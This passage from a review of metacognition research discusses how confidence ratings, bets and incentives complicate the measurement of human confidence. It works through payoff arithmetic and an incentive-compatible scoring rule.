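The payoffs make this result harder to interpret. If the chance of being right is c, the safe bet earns c on average and the risky bet earns 2c − (1 − c), or 3c − 1. The risky bet is better whenever c is above 0.5. Even guesses would be right half the time, so people could have earned the most by taking the risky bet on every trial. But the experimenters told everyone not to keep choosing one option, and excluded people who gave the same response on every trial at either difficulty level. People must therefore have chosen between the bets using some threshold that didn't come from the payoffs.

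The groups also answered different questions. A person may remember a sequence poorly but expect an easy comparison, so a low memory report and a high bet would both make sense. But after each match judgment, everyone rated their confidence on the same five-point scale, and these later ratings were also more efficient in the betting group. The bets may have influenced the later ratings, or the prospect of betting may have made people monitor their memory more closely. In the second case, the action people had to take would have changed how they formed their confidence, as the change of task may have done in the rat recordings.

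### Ratings are actions too

Most of these studies treat a rating as a measure of the first stage and a bet, a request or a switch as a measure of the second. But a person who gives a rating also has to decide how much confidence each point on the scale requires, which means setting five thresholds on a six-point scale. Suppose these are confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Someone with a confidence of 0.70 then gives a 3. The rating would become a 4 if a bold partner led that person to lower every threshold by 0.1, or if the thresholds stayed the same and confidence rose to 0.80.

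A rating therefore has the same ambiguity as a decision to opt out. Adding more points to the scale doesn't remove it, because a person can shift all the thresholds together. Ratings are better evidence of which answers a person trusts more, because wherever the thresholds are, a higher rating reflects more confidence as long as they stay fixed.

Researchers can use incentives to test whether confidence ratings are free of the influences that affect other actions. The reward for a correct answer should affect whether a person gambles on it, but not how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. Yet Lebreton and colleagues (2018) found that the prospect of winning money raised confidence ratings and the prospect of losing money lowered them. Locke and colleagues (2020) varied the payoffs for the two possible answers and found that some people wrongly let the payoffs affect their confidence.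 Either the incentives changed what people believed, or they changed how people used the rating scale. In both cases, experimenters can't assume that raising the stakes moves only the action threshold.

Incentives have also complicated research on training. Nagamura and colleagues describe a study by Carpenter and colleagues in which feedback on people's confidence appeared to improve their metacognitive efficiency. Rouy and colleagues later argued that inconsistent incentives and rating scales could explain the improvement, and found no real gain when they repeated the study with better controls.

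Paying people for honest ratings is a partial solution. Suppose a person states a confidence of r, and the experimenter then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below r, the person earns 1 if the answer was right. If it is above r, the person plays a lottery that pays 1 with a probability equal to the number drawn. When the person's true confidence is c, the average payment is

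rc + (1 − r²)/2

Average earnings are highest when stated confidence, r, equals actual confidence, c, so people do best by reporting honestly. But small exaggerations reduce earnings only slightly. A person with a confidence of 0.65 earns 0.711 on average by stating 0.65 and 0.700 by stating 0.80. Lebreton and colleagues also rewarded accurate ratings, but the prospect of gains and losses still biased what people reported.

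Measuring brain activity does not solve the problem either, because researchers usually identify a confidence signal by its relationship to ratings, bets or other behaviour. Bang and colleagues, for example, estimated private confidence using a model fitted to ratings. An area that appears to represent confidence may therefore represent the report people are preparing, unless the experimenters vary the report separately from confidence.

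No measure captures the first stage, the estimate of confidence, directly, but some combinations of measures are more informative than others. If one estimate guides ratings, bets and requests for another look, a change in it should affect all three, by amounts that depend on their thresholds, whereas a change in the threshold for betting should affect only the bets. Koriat and Goldsmith nearly tested this in their first experiment, but they collected ratings only before telling people the penalty for errors. Repeating the ratings afterwards would have helped show whether the penalty changed people's confidence as well as their willingness to answer, although general caution could still have lowered both the ratings and the willingness to answer.
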